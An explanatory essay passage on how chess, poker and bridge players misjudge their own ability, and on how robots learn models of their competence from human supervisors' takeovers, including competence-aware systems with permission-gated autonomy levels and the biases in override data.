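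The players expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly 2 to 1. An advantage of 89 points gives an expected score of 62.5% to 37.5%, or about 1.7 to 1, and 2 to 1 would take 120 points. The players' answers about their true ability and about the match therefore roughly agree. This matters because "true ability" could mean how well someone plays on a good day, whereas a prediction about a match is less open to interpretation.

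Young's article describes the match result these players expected as a "resounding victory", which is a little strong. If no games are drawn, a player with a 62.5% chance of winning each game will win a ten-game match about 69%, tie it 18% and lose it 13% of the time.

One year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. This test is demanding because a player who was really 80 points better than her rating but claimed to be 160 points better would fail it. But Young reports no evidence in the later ratings that the players had been stronger than their original ratings suggested. She puts the share who had reached their claimed rating at about 8% after both six and twelve months.

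Low-rated players overestimated themselves most, while the self-ratings of top players were accurate.

### Forecasts for a single tournament

A player can also be wrong about how she will do in an upcoming tournament. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked players at two poker tournaments in California and a chess tournament in Sintra, Portugal, to predict what percentage of the field would finish below them. Players earned more for more accurate forecasts, up to $20 in poker and €10 in chess.

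| | Winter poker | Spring poker | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts analysed | 122 | 116 | 60 |
| Average overestimate (percentiles) | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Variation in results that the forecasts explained | 0.1% | 0.7% | 39% |
| Players who predicted a finish in the top tenth | 18.4% | 15.4% | 13.4% |

Chess and poker players were too optimistic by similar amounts, but only the chess players' forecasts helped to predict the final standings. Luck may explain much of this difference. Good poker players can go out early with a poor hand, so even players who knew their long-run ability exactly could hardly predict their place in one tournament. Given that uncertainty, though, they should have forecast finishes closer to the middle of the field.

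The organisers in Sintra had posted everyone's rating at the entrance. The players' estimates of how many people had a lower rating than theirs were very good, correlating at 0.87 with the true figures. But the players didn't fully use this knowledge in their forecasts. Park and Santos-Pinto could predict the results better when they combined a player's forecast with her estimate of her place in the ratings than when they used the forecast alone.

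At the same level of experience, stronger players made smaller errors, by about 3 percentiles for every 100 rating points. Having played more tournaments did not reduce the errors, and the estimated effect was a slight increase.

More than a third of the chess entrants did not return the survey. If they were more modest than those who did, the true bias was smaller than the measured one. The prizes were also small, and Park and Santos-Pinto cannot rule out that larger ones would have removed the bias.

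### Why players overrate themselves

Ratings that lag behind improvement would make an accurate self-rating look too high. This must happen to some players, especially children who are improving quickly, but the rating formula limits how long it lasts. With K at 20, a player who is really 89 points better than her rating gains about 2.5 points per game against equally rated opponents. The gain shrinks as her rating rises, but half the gap should disappear in about 25 games and three quarters in 50. Someone who played only a few games that year would not have caught up. But if lag were the main explanation, many more active players should have come close to their claimed ratings, and the share who had reached them should have grown between the sixth month and the twelfth. Heck and colleagues also found signs of overconfidence in every sociodemographic group they studied, and most of those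 groups are unlikely to have been improving fast.

Regression to the mean could help explain why low-rated players seemed the most overconfident. Suppose two players both have a true strength of 1500, but one has a rating of 1450 after a bad run and the other has 1550 after a good one. If both correctly say 1500, the first looks overconfident by 50 points and the second underconfident by 50. But these errors cancel out, so chance in the ratings cannot produce an average overconfidence of 89 points. Regression to the mean also implies that top players should seem too modest, and they did not.

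The psychologist David Dunning offers another reason for the pattern among weaker players. In the APS Observer article *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, he says that people who lack expertise also lack the expertise to recognise that they lack it. That explanation works better for jokes or grammar than for tournament chess, because a beginner can read her own rating without any skill at chess.

Bridge provides a closer test. *Unskilled and optimistic* (Simons, 2013) followed competitive players at a local club for two months. They predicted their results before each session and afterwards learned their actual results and how accurate their predictions had been. They knew how they compared with the other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept predicting better results than they achieved. The weaker players were the most overconfident. Simons, who also worked on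 the chess study, suggests that the cause may be a form of irrational optimism, in which people expect to do better this time.

This fits the chess players well, since they too knew the facts but drew too flattering a conclusion from them. It also fits the forecasts in Sintra. The managers studied by Huffman et al. had likewise seen how they ranked in earlier workplace tournaments, but 48% predicted a better result than their record justified, while 21% predicted a worse one.

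It is harder to establish whether people believe this because they *want* to. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which very overconfident people with low ability reported unusually high life satisfaction, which would give them a reason to keep the belief. The researchers had not predicted this result and wanted further studies before anyone relied on it.

People might also come to overrate themselves without any such motive. The experiment in *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation* found that people respond less to feedback the better they think of themselves. Suppose a win raises a player's opinion of herself by 10 points. She is now a little less sensitive to feedback, so an equally informative loss lowers her opinion by only 9. Over many games, she could come to overrate herself even if her wins and losses balance. But the bias in the experiment was only about 1% of the strength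 of the feedback, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 89 points.

Optimism seems to be the best explanation for the average overestimate, while rating lag and regression to the mean seem to explain some individual cases and some of the difference between weak and strong players. None of the studies explains why top players judge their own ability accurately. They may have learned to be realistic, or realistic players may be more likely to work on their weaknesses and reach the top.

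### How this bears on the 2009 account

Kahneman and Klein proposed their conditions to explain skill, and chess players do become skilled, so the survey does not contradict them. It also supports their advice not to take high confidence at face value. But it counts against the hopeful idea that feedback which trains people's judgement will also correct their view of their own ability.

The failure is partial, though, because an error of 89 points is small when the players at Sintra had ratings from 1090 to 2441. Park and Santos-Pinto mention a survey at General Electric in which 58% of a sample of white-collar employees put their own performance in the top tenth, compared with only 13.4% of the chess players. Ratings may have kept the chess players realistic, but the poker players had no such ratings and weren't much worse on this measure, so payment for accuracy or the form of the question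 may also have mattered.

Young suggests that if overconfidence is a deep-seated human bias, better feedback would be unlikely to reduce it in medicine or finance. The chess study cannot show this, because every player in it had a rating. To learn how much ratings help, researchers would need to compare these players with equally experienced ones who had never been rated.

Perhaps chess players get the wrong kind of feedback for judging their own ability. Weather forecasters can check their stated probabilities against the weather, but nobody checks a chess player's claim that she is 150 points stronger than her rating. The bridge study is evidence against this explanation, since its players did learn how accurate their predictions were. However, they had only two months at one club, while forecasters have years of practice.

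### Confidence in a single move

A player who overestimates her ability by 89 rating points may still judge well which of her moves to doubt. Raising her confidence in every move by the same amount would harm her calibration, but she would still be surer of good moves than of bad ones.

Moore and Healy distinguish overestimating one's performance, ranking oneself too high compared with others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are correct, and they find the third kind of overconfidence the most persistent. A player's claim to deserve a higher rating belongs mainly to the second kind, and excessive certainty about a move belongs to the third, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. *Waste Reduction Strategies*, a review of talent selection in sport, lists chess players' predictions of their opponents' moves as a case where confidence exceeds accuracy. Predicting an opponent's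 move is a different task from choosing one's own, but the example suggests that skill at chess does not prevent this kind of error.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) tested more directly whether players' first ideas deserve trust. Thirty-four players looked at four positions. They had 15 seconds to write down the move they thought best, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four more minutes to calculate, after which they could keep or change their first choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, graded each move from 1 (a losing blunder) to 5 (the best move). Masters did better than weaker players in both their fast and slow choices. The near-experts improved with the extra time, but the masters did not.

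The experiment tested only ten masters on four positions and could easily have missed a modest benefit from deliberation, so it is weak evidence that masters can safely play the first move they think of. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) found that both stronger and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating on tactical problems. In a follow-up to the 2022 study, Raab et al. tested slightly weaker players and found that the first moves lower-rated players thought of were not clearly better than their later ones. How far a player should trust a first idea therefore depends on her strength and on the position.

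These experiments measure how good a player's first idea is, but not whether the player can tell how good it is. Researchers could easily ask players after the first 15 seconds how confident they are in their move. If a master felt 90% sure of her strong first moves and 60% sure of her weak ones, she could use her confidence to decide when to keep thinking. Even without that question, researchers could check whether players mostly changed their weak first moves and kept the strong ones. The average grade alone might not show this, because a player who corrects one mistake and spoils one good move ends up with about the same total.

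### Where strong players spend their time

In a timed game, how long players think about a move gives some indication of their doubts. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12 million games from the website Lichess to see whether players think longer in positions where it helps.

For each position, the researchers had the chess program Stockfish pick a move after looking just one step ahead, and then find the best move with a search 15 steps deep. They defined the benefit of thinking as

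benefit = value of the best move − value of the quick move

where value is the estimated probability of winning, judged by the deeper search. Suppose the quick move captures a pawn but allows a winning attack, which leaves a 30% chance of winning, while a careful defensive move keeps the chance at 70%. The benefit is 0.4. If both searches choose the same move, it is zero.

Players spent longer on positions where the benefit was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. The link was stronger among higher-rated players at every speed of play, as we would expect if players learn from experience which positions are unsafe to answer quickly. Still, the link was weak, with typical correlations within a game of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

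Players also slowed down in some positions where the quick move was the best one. They did so when a deeper search could have greatly changed the values of the available moves. The extra time was reasonable because a player could not have known the quick move was best without checking.

These results show some sensitivity to the risk of error, but Russek and colleagues compared a chess program's quick move with a better move from the same program. They did not know what each player had first wanted to play. Players may have slowed down because the position looked complicated, without any sense that their own first idea was wrong. Similarly, a fire commander can notice that a fire is strange without noticing that his own judgement is faulty.

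In a related study reported by Silicon Canals, players with more time for the whole game tended to make better moves, but within a game, the moves they thought about longest tended to be worse. This is probably because players think longer in difficult positions, which they may still not solve, and not because long thought causes mistakes. An onlooker could therefore take a long pause as a sign that the next move is less likely to be the best one, even if the player is convinced that it is.

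### Which practice builds skill

Ratings come from game results, but playing games may be an inefficient way to improve. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) followed the activities and ratings of 44,213 Chess.com players through the site's own records. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games. Activities closer to deliberate practice, or training designed to improve a particular skill, brought substantially more improvement for the time spent. Players chose their own activities, so those who trained more may also have been more ambitious, but the records are more reliable than players' memories of how much they practised.

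A likely reason is that a lost game doesn't show which of forty moves was the mistake, whereas a tactical puzzle shows the solution as soon as the player has chosen a move. Players can learn more from their games too. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, by Schut, Russek and colleagues, also links faster learning to more varied experience.

Puzzles would also be a good way to practise judging one's own moves. A player could write down how sure she is of her answer before looking at the solution, and after a few hundred puzzles count how many of the answers she was 90% sure of were right. She can't learn this from her rating, however many games she plays.

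## How a robot learns a model of its competence from human interventions

A robot can automatically log every decision it makes and how the person watching it responded, whereas a chess player has to make a habit of writing down how sure she is before she sees the solution. Researchers have used robots' logs to give them a *competence model*, a learned estimate of where the robot can act without human help. The person who watches the robot and may take over is its *supervisor*, and an *intervention* is the supervisor's override or correction of the robot's actions.

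A robot without a model of its own competence has to treat every situation alike. If it always waits for help, it saves nobody any work, but if it never waits, it will eventually make a mistake, such as dropping something fragile. Designers can set limits in advance, for example by letting a car drive itself only on highways, in daylight and clear weather. But Basich, Svegliato and colleagues point out in *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022) that designers cannot anticipate everything a robot will meet, and that early tests can make it look more capable than it is. The limits therefore need to change once the robot is at work.

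Interventions are a convenient source of data on a robot's competence because recording them takes no extra effort from the supervisor, who is there for safety and would take over anyway. Letting the robot fail would also reveal its limits, but would lead to breakages and collisions. However, a takeover prevents us from seeing whether the robot would have succeeded, so it doesn't establish that the robot would have failed.

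### Four levels and four signals

Connor Basich and his colleagues introduced the best-developed formal version, the competence-aware system, in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). It starts from a *domain model*, which lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probable results of each action and the costs. An ordinary planning program would use this model to find the cheapest way to the goal. A competence-aware system chooses a level of autonomy along with each action:

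| Level | How the robot acts | What the supervisor does | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | It hands the action over | Performs the action | No signal |
| Verified autonomy | It asks first | Says yes or no | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised autonomy | It acts at once | Watches, ready to take over | Override, no signal |
| Unsupervised autonomy | It acts alone | Nothing | No signal, or rarely an override |

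At the start, the designers set an *autonomy profile*, which lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each situation. The robot has to learn a *feedback profile*, which gives the probability of each supervisor response for a given situation, action and level. The system uses every response as a labelled example to train a statistical model that predicts the next one.

The robot learns only how the supervisor responds, and does not get better at opening doors or overtaking. Basich and his colleagues assume that the domain model is already good enough wherever the supervisor would let the robot act by itself.

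### One decision at a door

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that delivers packages on a campus. When the robot reaches a closed door, its autonomy profile at first allows only no autonomy, in which it has a person open the door, or verified autonomy, in which it asks for approval to open the door itself.

To choose, the robot needs to predict what will happen at each level. If it asks first,

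P(door opens) = P(approval) × P(robot succeeds)

and if it acts under supervision,

P(door opens) = P(no override) × P(robot succeeds) + P(override) × P(person succeeds)

Suppose the supervisor lets the robot go ahead 90% of the time, the robot succeeds at 95% of its attempts, and a person always succeeds. The door then opens 85.5% of the time after a request and 95.5% of the time under supervision.

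The robot also compares costs. In one of the later driving simulations, human control cost 10, answering a request 2 and watching 1. A refusal added 3, and an override added 10 because the person then finished the job. Applied to the door, with *p* as the probability that the supervisor lets the robot open it, the expected costs are

no autonomy = 10

verified autonomy = 2 + 13(1 − p)

supervised autonomy = 1 + 10(1 − p)

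The 13 consists of 3 for the refusal and 10 for the person who must then open the door. For simplicity, these sums leave out the robot's own failures.

| | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Verified autonomy | 13.7 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Supervised autonomy | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Before any feedback, the robot assigns equal probability to approval and refusal. Asking has an expected cost of 8.5, which is less than 10, so the robot asks. The supervisor looks at the door and approves, and the robot opens it. The robot then logs the closed door, the action, the level and the approval as one entry.

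The simulated systems retrained a statistical model on such entries, but a simple count shows the effect. If the robot starts as though it had already received one yes and one no, its estimate of *p* is

(approvals + 1) / (answers + 2)

One approval raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, and eight in a row raise it to 90%. Eight refusals would instead lower it to 10%, and the robot would then call a person without asking, because asking would be worse than handing over.

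### Permission to try a new level

After eight approvals, the robot might do better to open doors under supervision. If the supervisor overrode it only as often as she would have refused approval, the cost would fall from 3.3 to 2. But the robot has never opened a door under supervision, so its feedback profile for that level may still be the initial guess. If that guess is a 50% chance of an override, supervised autonomy seems to cost 6. A robot that always chose the level with the lowest estimated cost would then keep asking for approval and never test the guess. Similarly, a manager who abandons a new process after one bad result never finds out whether it would have worked.

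Basich and his colleagues therefore have the robot explore only with permission, which they call *gated exploration*. From time to time, the robot considers a level adjacent to those it may already use. In the later simulations, it picked this level at random, favouring levels that seemed efficient and those it had not picked for a long time. If the level is new, the robot must ask the supervisor before adding it to the autonomy profile for that action in that situation. If she refuses, the profile stays the same.

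A robot that begins with levels the supervisor accepts, and adds others only in this way, can never act at a level she would forbid. Basich and colleagues prove this and call the property *level-safety*. It guarantees only that the robot has permission, so a robot that breaks glass doors is still level-safe if the supervisor wrongly let it open them alone.

In the door example, the autonomy profile limits which level of autonomy the robot can choose. Unsupervised autonomy requires nothing from the supervisor, so if the profile allowed it, the robot would choose this level at every door that the domain model predicts will open.

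### Competence of the robot and supervisor together

Basich and his colleagues define the competence of a system, for an action in a situation, as the level of autonomy that would cost least if the system knew the supervisor's true probabilities of giving each signal. In symbols,

χ(s, a) = the level *l* that minimises q(s, a, l; λ_H)

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action and λ_H the supervisor's true feedback distribution. The function *q* is the expected total cost of taking the action at that level and then continuing to the goal by the best plan.

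They emphasise that competence describes the human and the robot together and is "explicitly not just a measure of the underlying agent's technical capabilities". Two identical robots can therefore differ in competence. Suppose one robot's supervisor refuses every request at a heavy door and the other's always agrees. The first robot's competence there is no autonomy, while the second's may be unsupervised autonomy.

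For example, one simulated supervisor in the 2022 paper, a "conscientious" driver, takes over when the car holds up traffic behind it. The car learns to hand over control when there is a vehicle behind it, even though that vehicle doesn't affect how well the car can pass an obstacle.

Under this definition, a robot that may be unable to detect black ice can still learn to hand over where its supervisor always takes the wheel. Nobody has to choose an arbitrary success rate above which the robot counts as competent. The definition also accounts for supervisors who distrust the robot so much that they constantly override it at its highest permitted level, when a lower level may work better.

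But the robot learns to predict its supervisor, so "competence" is a misleading name for the result if the question is whether the robot knows its own limits. Even if its predictions were perfectly calibrated, they would reflect its ability to open the doors only if she judges that ability correctly.

### What the theorem guarantees

A system is *level-optimal* in a situation if it acts at the level that matches its competence there. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system using gated exploration will become level-optimal in every situation as the amount of feedback grows without limit. The main step uses the law of large numbers to show that, as answers about a particular kind of door accumulate, the share of approvals approaches the supervisor's true probability of approving. When further answers are no longer expected to change the choice of level, the robot stops exploring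 and uses the most efficient level it is allowed.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The supervisor's feedback is stationary, meaning that her probabilities of giving each signal stay fixed. A supervisor who is still learning to trust the robot violates this until her behaviour settles.
- Her feedback is consistent. Each situation has one correct signal, and she gives it with at least some minimum probability.
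- The robot keeps receiving feedback on every combination of situation and action.
- The robot can reach the right level through a series of levels that she permits.

Basich and his colleagues note that if the feedback is so inconsistent that it looks random, the system will still converge to its competence, but that competence may be low. The requirement that the robot leave nothing unvisited is hard to meet outside a simulation, because a robot that crosses the same few corridors every day gets no feedback about the rest of the building. The theorem also sets no limit on how long learning takes.

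### How fast the simulated systems learned

The 2022 paper simulated the system on two driving tasks, which gives some idea of how fast it learns. In the first, a car planned routes on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. On one fixed route, fewer than 40 signals lowered its average cost considerably. Across random routes, the paper compared supervisors with different minimum probabilities of giving the correct signal. The car became fully level-optimal in all reachable situations with each supervisor, but it needed roughly twice as many signals when this probability was 0.8 as when it was 0.9 or 1. A supervisor who began at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after each trip slowed the car's learning very little. The car also changed its routes to avoid the town centre and the university, where it would have needed more help.

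The second task was to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. The car needed slightly more than 100 signals to become level-optimal in the reachable situations, even though this task covers a single manoeuvre. Basich and his colleagues attribute the slower learning to stricter permission. The simulated supervisor permitted unsupervised autonomy only once the estimated chance of an override was below 5%, compared with 15% on the Amherst map. To be 95% confident that overrides are rarer than 15%, one would need 19 attempts in a row without any, and for 5%, one would need 59. The simulated systems relied on estimates and did not require this much confidence, but the comparison shows why a stricter limit takes longer to meet.

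Every supervisor in these simulations was a program that followed fixed rules, apart from some random signals. One rule was to override a right turn if something blocked the view and both a pedestrian and another vehicle were present. The theorem's assumptions about the supervisor were therefore largely true by design, and the results show how fast the method learns when those assumptions hold. In the driving tasks, the best level was always either full human control or full autonomy, so the simulations used the two middle levels as steps towards one of the extremes. They did not test whether a robot can learn to stay at a middle level when that is best.

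### When correct feedback looks random

Suppose a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them open, and its model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of door. Its supervisor does, and she makes no mistakes, so she approves every push door and refuses every pull door. If the building has equal numbers of each, the robot records as many approvals as refusals for what seems to be the same closed door.

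| What the robot distinguishes | Approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Closed doors | 50% | 50% |
| Closed push doors | 100% | 0% |
| Closed pull doors | 0% | 100% |

With the costs used earlier, the robot would ask at every door, at an average cost of 8.5. If only 30% of the doors were push doors, asking would cost 11.1, and the robot would call a person to every door, including those it could open. More answers would not help, because they would only confirm that 30% of the doors are push doors. The theorem still holds, but the system converges to the best level for closed doors in general.

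As with the doctor who worried about fever only after surgery, the judge is consistent and the model of the judge is too simple.

Basich and his colleagues saw signs of this problem on a real test vehicle. For each of two safety drivers, they correlated three types of override with 11 features in the car's model. The drivers responded to different things. One feature, for instance, had a correlation of 0.29 with a type of override for the first driver and −0.04 for the second. Basich and his colleagues report that no correlation was stronger than 0.4 in either direction, although their own figures include one of −0.55. They conclude that the model lacked features that the drivers used. That is plausible, but a driver who responds to a combination of recorded features could also produce weak correlations with each one.

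### Searching for the missing feature

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* turns the apparent randomness into a clue. If the supervisor is consistent, a situation in which the robot cannot predict her response probably lacks a feature that she uses. The method searches for one among the features that the robot's sensors record but its planning model ignores:

1. Find a situation that the robot has met often enough (30 times in the experiments) and in which, for some action, it cannot predict any signal with high probability.
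2. Measure how strongly each unused feature, or set of features, correlates with the supervisor's responses there.
3. Add the best candidate to the feedback profile and train the profile again on three quarters of the data.
4. Keep the feature if predictions improve by a set amount on the remaining quarter.

In the campus simulation, the robot at first considered only how much traffic there was at a crosswalk and whether a door was open or closed. The supervisor also considered visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door and whether it had to be pushed or pulled. Basich and his colleagues added decoys, such as door colour, which matched door size perfectly in one building but which the supervisor ignored. She also gave a random signal 5% of the time.

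When the robot delivered packages between random rooms, the search brought it close to 100% level-optimality. When it repeated a single delivery, the search did not find the missing feature for crosswalks, because the robot used only one crosswalk and visibility there never varied. The manager who hires only high scorers has the same problem. Even so, a robot without the search did much worse on the repeated delivery, where it was level-optimal in fewer than 40% of the situations it visited despite receiving over 100 more signals.

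The 2022 paper tested a later version on the driving tasks with simulated supervisors who responded to snow, darkness or traffic behind the car. With the search, the car needed fewer than 50 signals on the obstacle-passing task to reach full or nearly full level-optimality in the situations it visited. Without it, the car learned to hand over control unnecessarily in many situations.

The method cannot create new features, so if the robot has no sensor that can tell a push door from a pull door, the supervisor's answers will continue to look random. The method can also mistake an inconsistent supervisor for a missing feature, although the final check on fresh data makes the robot less likely to adopt an irrelevant feature.

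### Thresholds of doubt

An earlier method uses human takeovers to set how much uncertainty is acceptable in a robot's decisions. It comes from imitation learning, in which a program, called the novice, learns to act from examples of an expert's actions. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) let a human driver take control whenever she judged that the novice had entered an unsafe situation. She kept control until the car was safe again, and her corrections became new examples for the novice.

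The novice consists of several neural networks, each of which proposes a steering angle and a speed. If the networks have seen many similar situations, their proposals should be close together. Kelly and colleagues define the novice's doubt as

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

where v₁ is the variance of the proposed steering angles and v₂ the variance of the proposed speeds. They record the doubt at every takeover and set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of these records. After 40 takeovers, for example, only the last ten count, because by then the novice is closest to its final form.

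They tested the threshold by starting a simulated car in situations below and above it. Every situation had a parked car less than eight metres ahead in each lane, so that the two groups would be broadly similar.

| | Doubt at or below the threshold | Doubt above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Road departures per kilometre | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Average time off the road | 1.6 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

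Collisions were about 12 times rarer below the threshold, and road departures 20 times rarer. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the level-optimality of a competence-aware system, because Kelly and colleagues compared doubt with what happened to the car rather than with what a supervisor would have said. They used the threshold only to assess the novice after training, and left for future work the step of having the car hand over control when its doubt rose too high.

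The threshold cannot catch every danger the driver saw. Because it is an average of the doubt levels at the takeovers, some takeovers must have happened at lower levels, unless all the values were identical. In those cases the networks agreed closely enough for the situation to count as safe, even though the driver saw a reason to step in. All the networks learned from the same examples, so they can make the same mistake, much as people with similar experience can be confidently wrong together in Koriat's account.

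### What followed

Later researchers have let the robot decide when to call for help. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests an intervention in novel situations, where the networks disagree, and in risky ones, where the robot estimates that it is unlikely to complete its task. The risk estimate could help when the networks agree on a bad action. The survey also describes BC-Z, which collects human takeovers across many tasks and uses the corrections to teach robots how to recover.

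Work on competence-aware systems has relaxed the assumption of a single supervisor with fixed habits. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) lets the system account for random changes in its operators' behaviour while keeping the same convergence guarantees. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, also extends the model to robots that cannot fully observe their situation and to supervisors who respond to what they expect the robot to do next. For example, if a driver brakes because she thinks the car is about to pull out, the original model would wrongly attribute her signal to what the car is doing now.

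*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) derives indicators of competence from the machine's own assessment of the state of the world, itself and its ability to reason and carry out tasks. Such an indicator could warn of trouble before a supervisor steps in, but someone would still have to compare it with how the tasks turned out.

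## When human interventions are a sound basis for a competence model

A robot that learns its limits from interventions depends on the judgement of the person who intervenes. A supervisor who takes over is predicting a failure, usually at once and sometimes without knowing exactly what alarmed her. We can therefore ask whether her judgement meets the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for a fire commander's. Applying those conditions to supervisors is an inference, because Kahneman and Klein did not write about robots and the robotics studies were not designed to test the conditions.

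On this reading, a supervisor's interventions deserve trust if:

- visible cues precede the robot's failures,
- she has had enough practice with this robot to learn those cues, and
- she finds out whether her interventions were needed.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a takeover makes her feedback selective. If the job then goes well, she may feel she was right to step in, although the robot might have managed by itself.

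The convergence theorem in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* requires the human supervisor to be consistent, but not right, because "true competence", as Basich and colleagues define it, depends on the supervisor's signals. The theorem can therefore hold even if she wrongly stops the robot at every glass door.

### What an override hides

Suppose a robot is about to take 1,000 actions and would fail in 5% of them. Its supervisor stops 80% of the failures and 10% of the sound actions.

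| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stops the robot | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Supervisor lets it act | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

She is a fairly good judge, since she is eight times as likely to stop an action that would fail as one that would succeed. But she stops 13.5% of all actions, and about 70% of the actions she stops would have succeeded. Sound actions are so much more common than failures that even a low rate of false alarms accounts for most of her stops.

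The robot's log does not record how the 135 stopped actions would have ended. Counting them all as failures, along with the ten failures that the supervisor missed, gives an apparent failure rate of 14.5%. Ignoring the stopped actions gives only 1.2%. The true rate of 5% lies between the two, but the robot cannot work it out from the log alone.

The problem gets worse as the robot improves, if the supervisor's habits stay the same:

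| Robot's failure rate | Actions stopped | Stops that were needless |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 93% |

This supervisor would stop even a perfect robot 10% of the time, so no robot could earn unsupervised autonomy from her under the 5% limit on overrides in the simulated obstacle task. A real supervisor might become less wary as the robot improved, which would help the robot but break the theorem's assumption that her behaviour stays fixed.

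A supervisor can be right to make a stop that turns out to be needless. If a collision costs 20 times as much as a stop, she should step in whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 5%, and most of her stops may then be needless. She can therefore prevent damage well and still produce poor labels for a competence model.

If a robot's supervisor made needless stops at the same rate everywhere, and caught the same share of failures, the robot could at least learn where it fails more often. Suppose instead that glass doors make her nervous. The robot fails at 2% of them, but she stops it at 30%. At doors with a loose handle it fails 20% of the time, but these doors look ordinary and she stops it at only 5%. A robot using a model trained on her overrides would hand over to her at glass doors and carry on alone at loose handles, and more of the same data would only make the model more confident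 in this mistake.

### What prompts people to take over

Real supervisors seem to respond mainly to a lack of progress. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 runs, and could take control whenever the arm seemed to be failing or making no progress.

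To analyse the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate program on each task to estimate how close every situation was to success. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. But before a takeover, its progress had typically levelled off or reversed over several steps.

Stalled progress is a cue that people can see, which is encouraging for the first condition, but it often appears some time after the mistake that caused it. Suppose a robot grips a cup badly at second 5 and struggles until its supervisor takes over at second 12. A competence model that links the override to the current action will learn to ask for help at second 12, although the robot needed it at second 5. A sudden failure, such as dropping the cup, may give no warning, so the supervisor's silence just before it doesn't mean she judged the action safe.

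Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simple model of when people intervene:

P(intervention) = α if V(now) − V(*k* steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

where *V* is the estimated value of the situation, δ is the progress expected over *k* steps, and α and β are probabilities taken from the human data. On data not used to fit it, the model caught 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real ones. A rule based on the quality of the current action did worse, at 45% and 11%. So stalled progress is the better predictor, but much of people's timing remains unexplained.

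The choice of simulated supervisor also affects which learning methods seem to work. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their success with four real supervisors. Simulated supervisors that reacted to stalled progress reproduced the ranking exactly, while those that reacted to the quality of the current action did not. Basich and colleagues tested competence-aware systems on simulated supervisors that followed rules about the current situation, so their results may not carry over fully to people.

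Even when a takeover is needed, the person may not then do the right thing. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8–69.9% of corrections. On average, the corrective actions led to a path about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of the intervention segments, the robot ended up further from its goal.

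These figures do not mean that a third or more of the takeovers were needless. Freeing a stuck robot may take several moves, and the first can look bad by itself. The program that scored the actions had also learned a particular way of doing each task. If it had learned to grasp an object from the right, it might give a lower score to a person who grasped it from the left, even if both ways work.

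The first moments of a takeover may be especially misleading. *ROVE* (2026) describes operators taking over a humanoid robot and controlling it with their own body and hand movements. Even skilled operators hesitated or drew back a hand while they adapted to the robot's pose. *ROVE* therefore separates this adaptation stage from the recovery that follows. In its experiments, a robot trained to imitate the interventions directly did worse than one trained only on ordinary demonstrations, and it often hesitated too.

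### When the robot's intentions are hard to see

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) counted needless interventions directly in an older experiment, reported in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*. They recruited 12 people to supervise simulated vehicles crossing a screen with obstacles. A vehicle detected each obstacle with 80% probability, and the supervisor had to remove any it missed. Supervisors lost twice as many points for a crash as for removing an obstacle. They could not see which obstacles a vehicle had detected and had to infer this from how it moved.

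The experiment compared three rules for when a vehicle should turn away from an obstacle it had detected:

| When the vehicle turned away | Needless removals per trial |
|---|---|
| At the last safe moment | 12.5 |
| Where this supervisor would expect it to | 7.3 |
| Early enough to give every obstacle a wide berth | 4.7 |

Under the first rule, until very late, a vehicle that had detected an obstacle looked the same as one that had not, so the supervisor had no valid cue when she needed one. Turning earlier gave her a cue, because if a vehicle kept going past the point where she expected it to turn, she could infer that it had probably not detected the obstacle.

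To find that point, McPherson and colleagues first recorded where each person stepped in as a vehicle drove towards an obstacle. In 397 of 440 cases, the vehicle could still have avoided a crash. The researchers then looked for the beliefs about the vehicle's agility that best explained each person's choices. They assumed that people act on a safety threshold with some random variation, and estimated the threshold from the average of each person's choices and the variation from their spread.

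The personal rule reduced needless removals, but it was not reliably different from the wide berth. The experiment therefore supports making a robot's intentions visible, but does not show that the robot must be tailored to each supervisor.

### Practice and confidence

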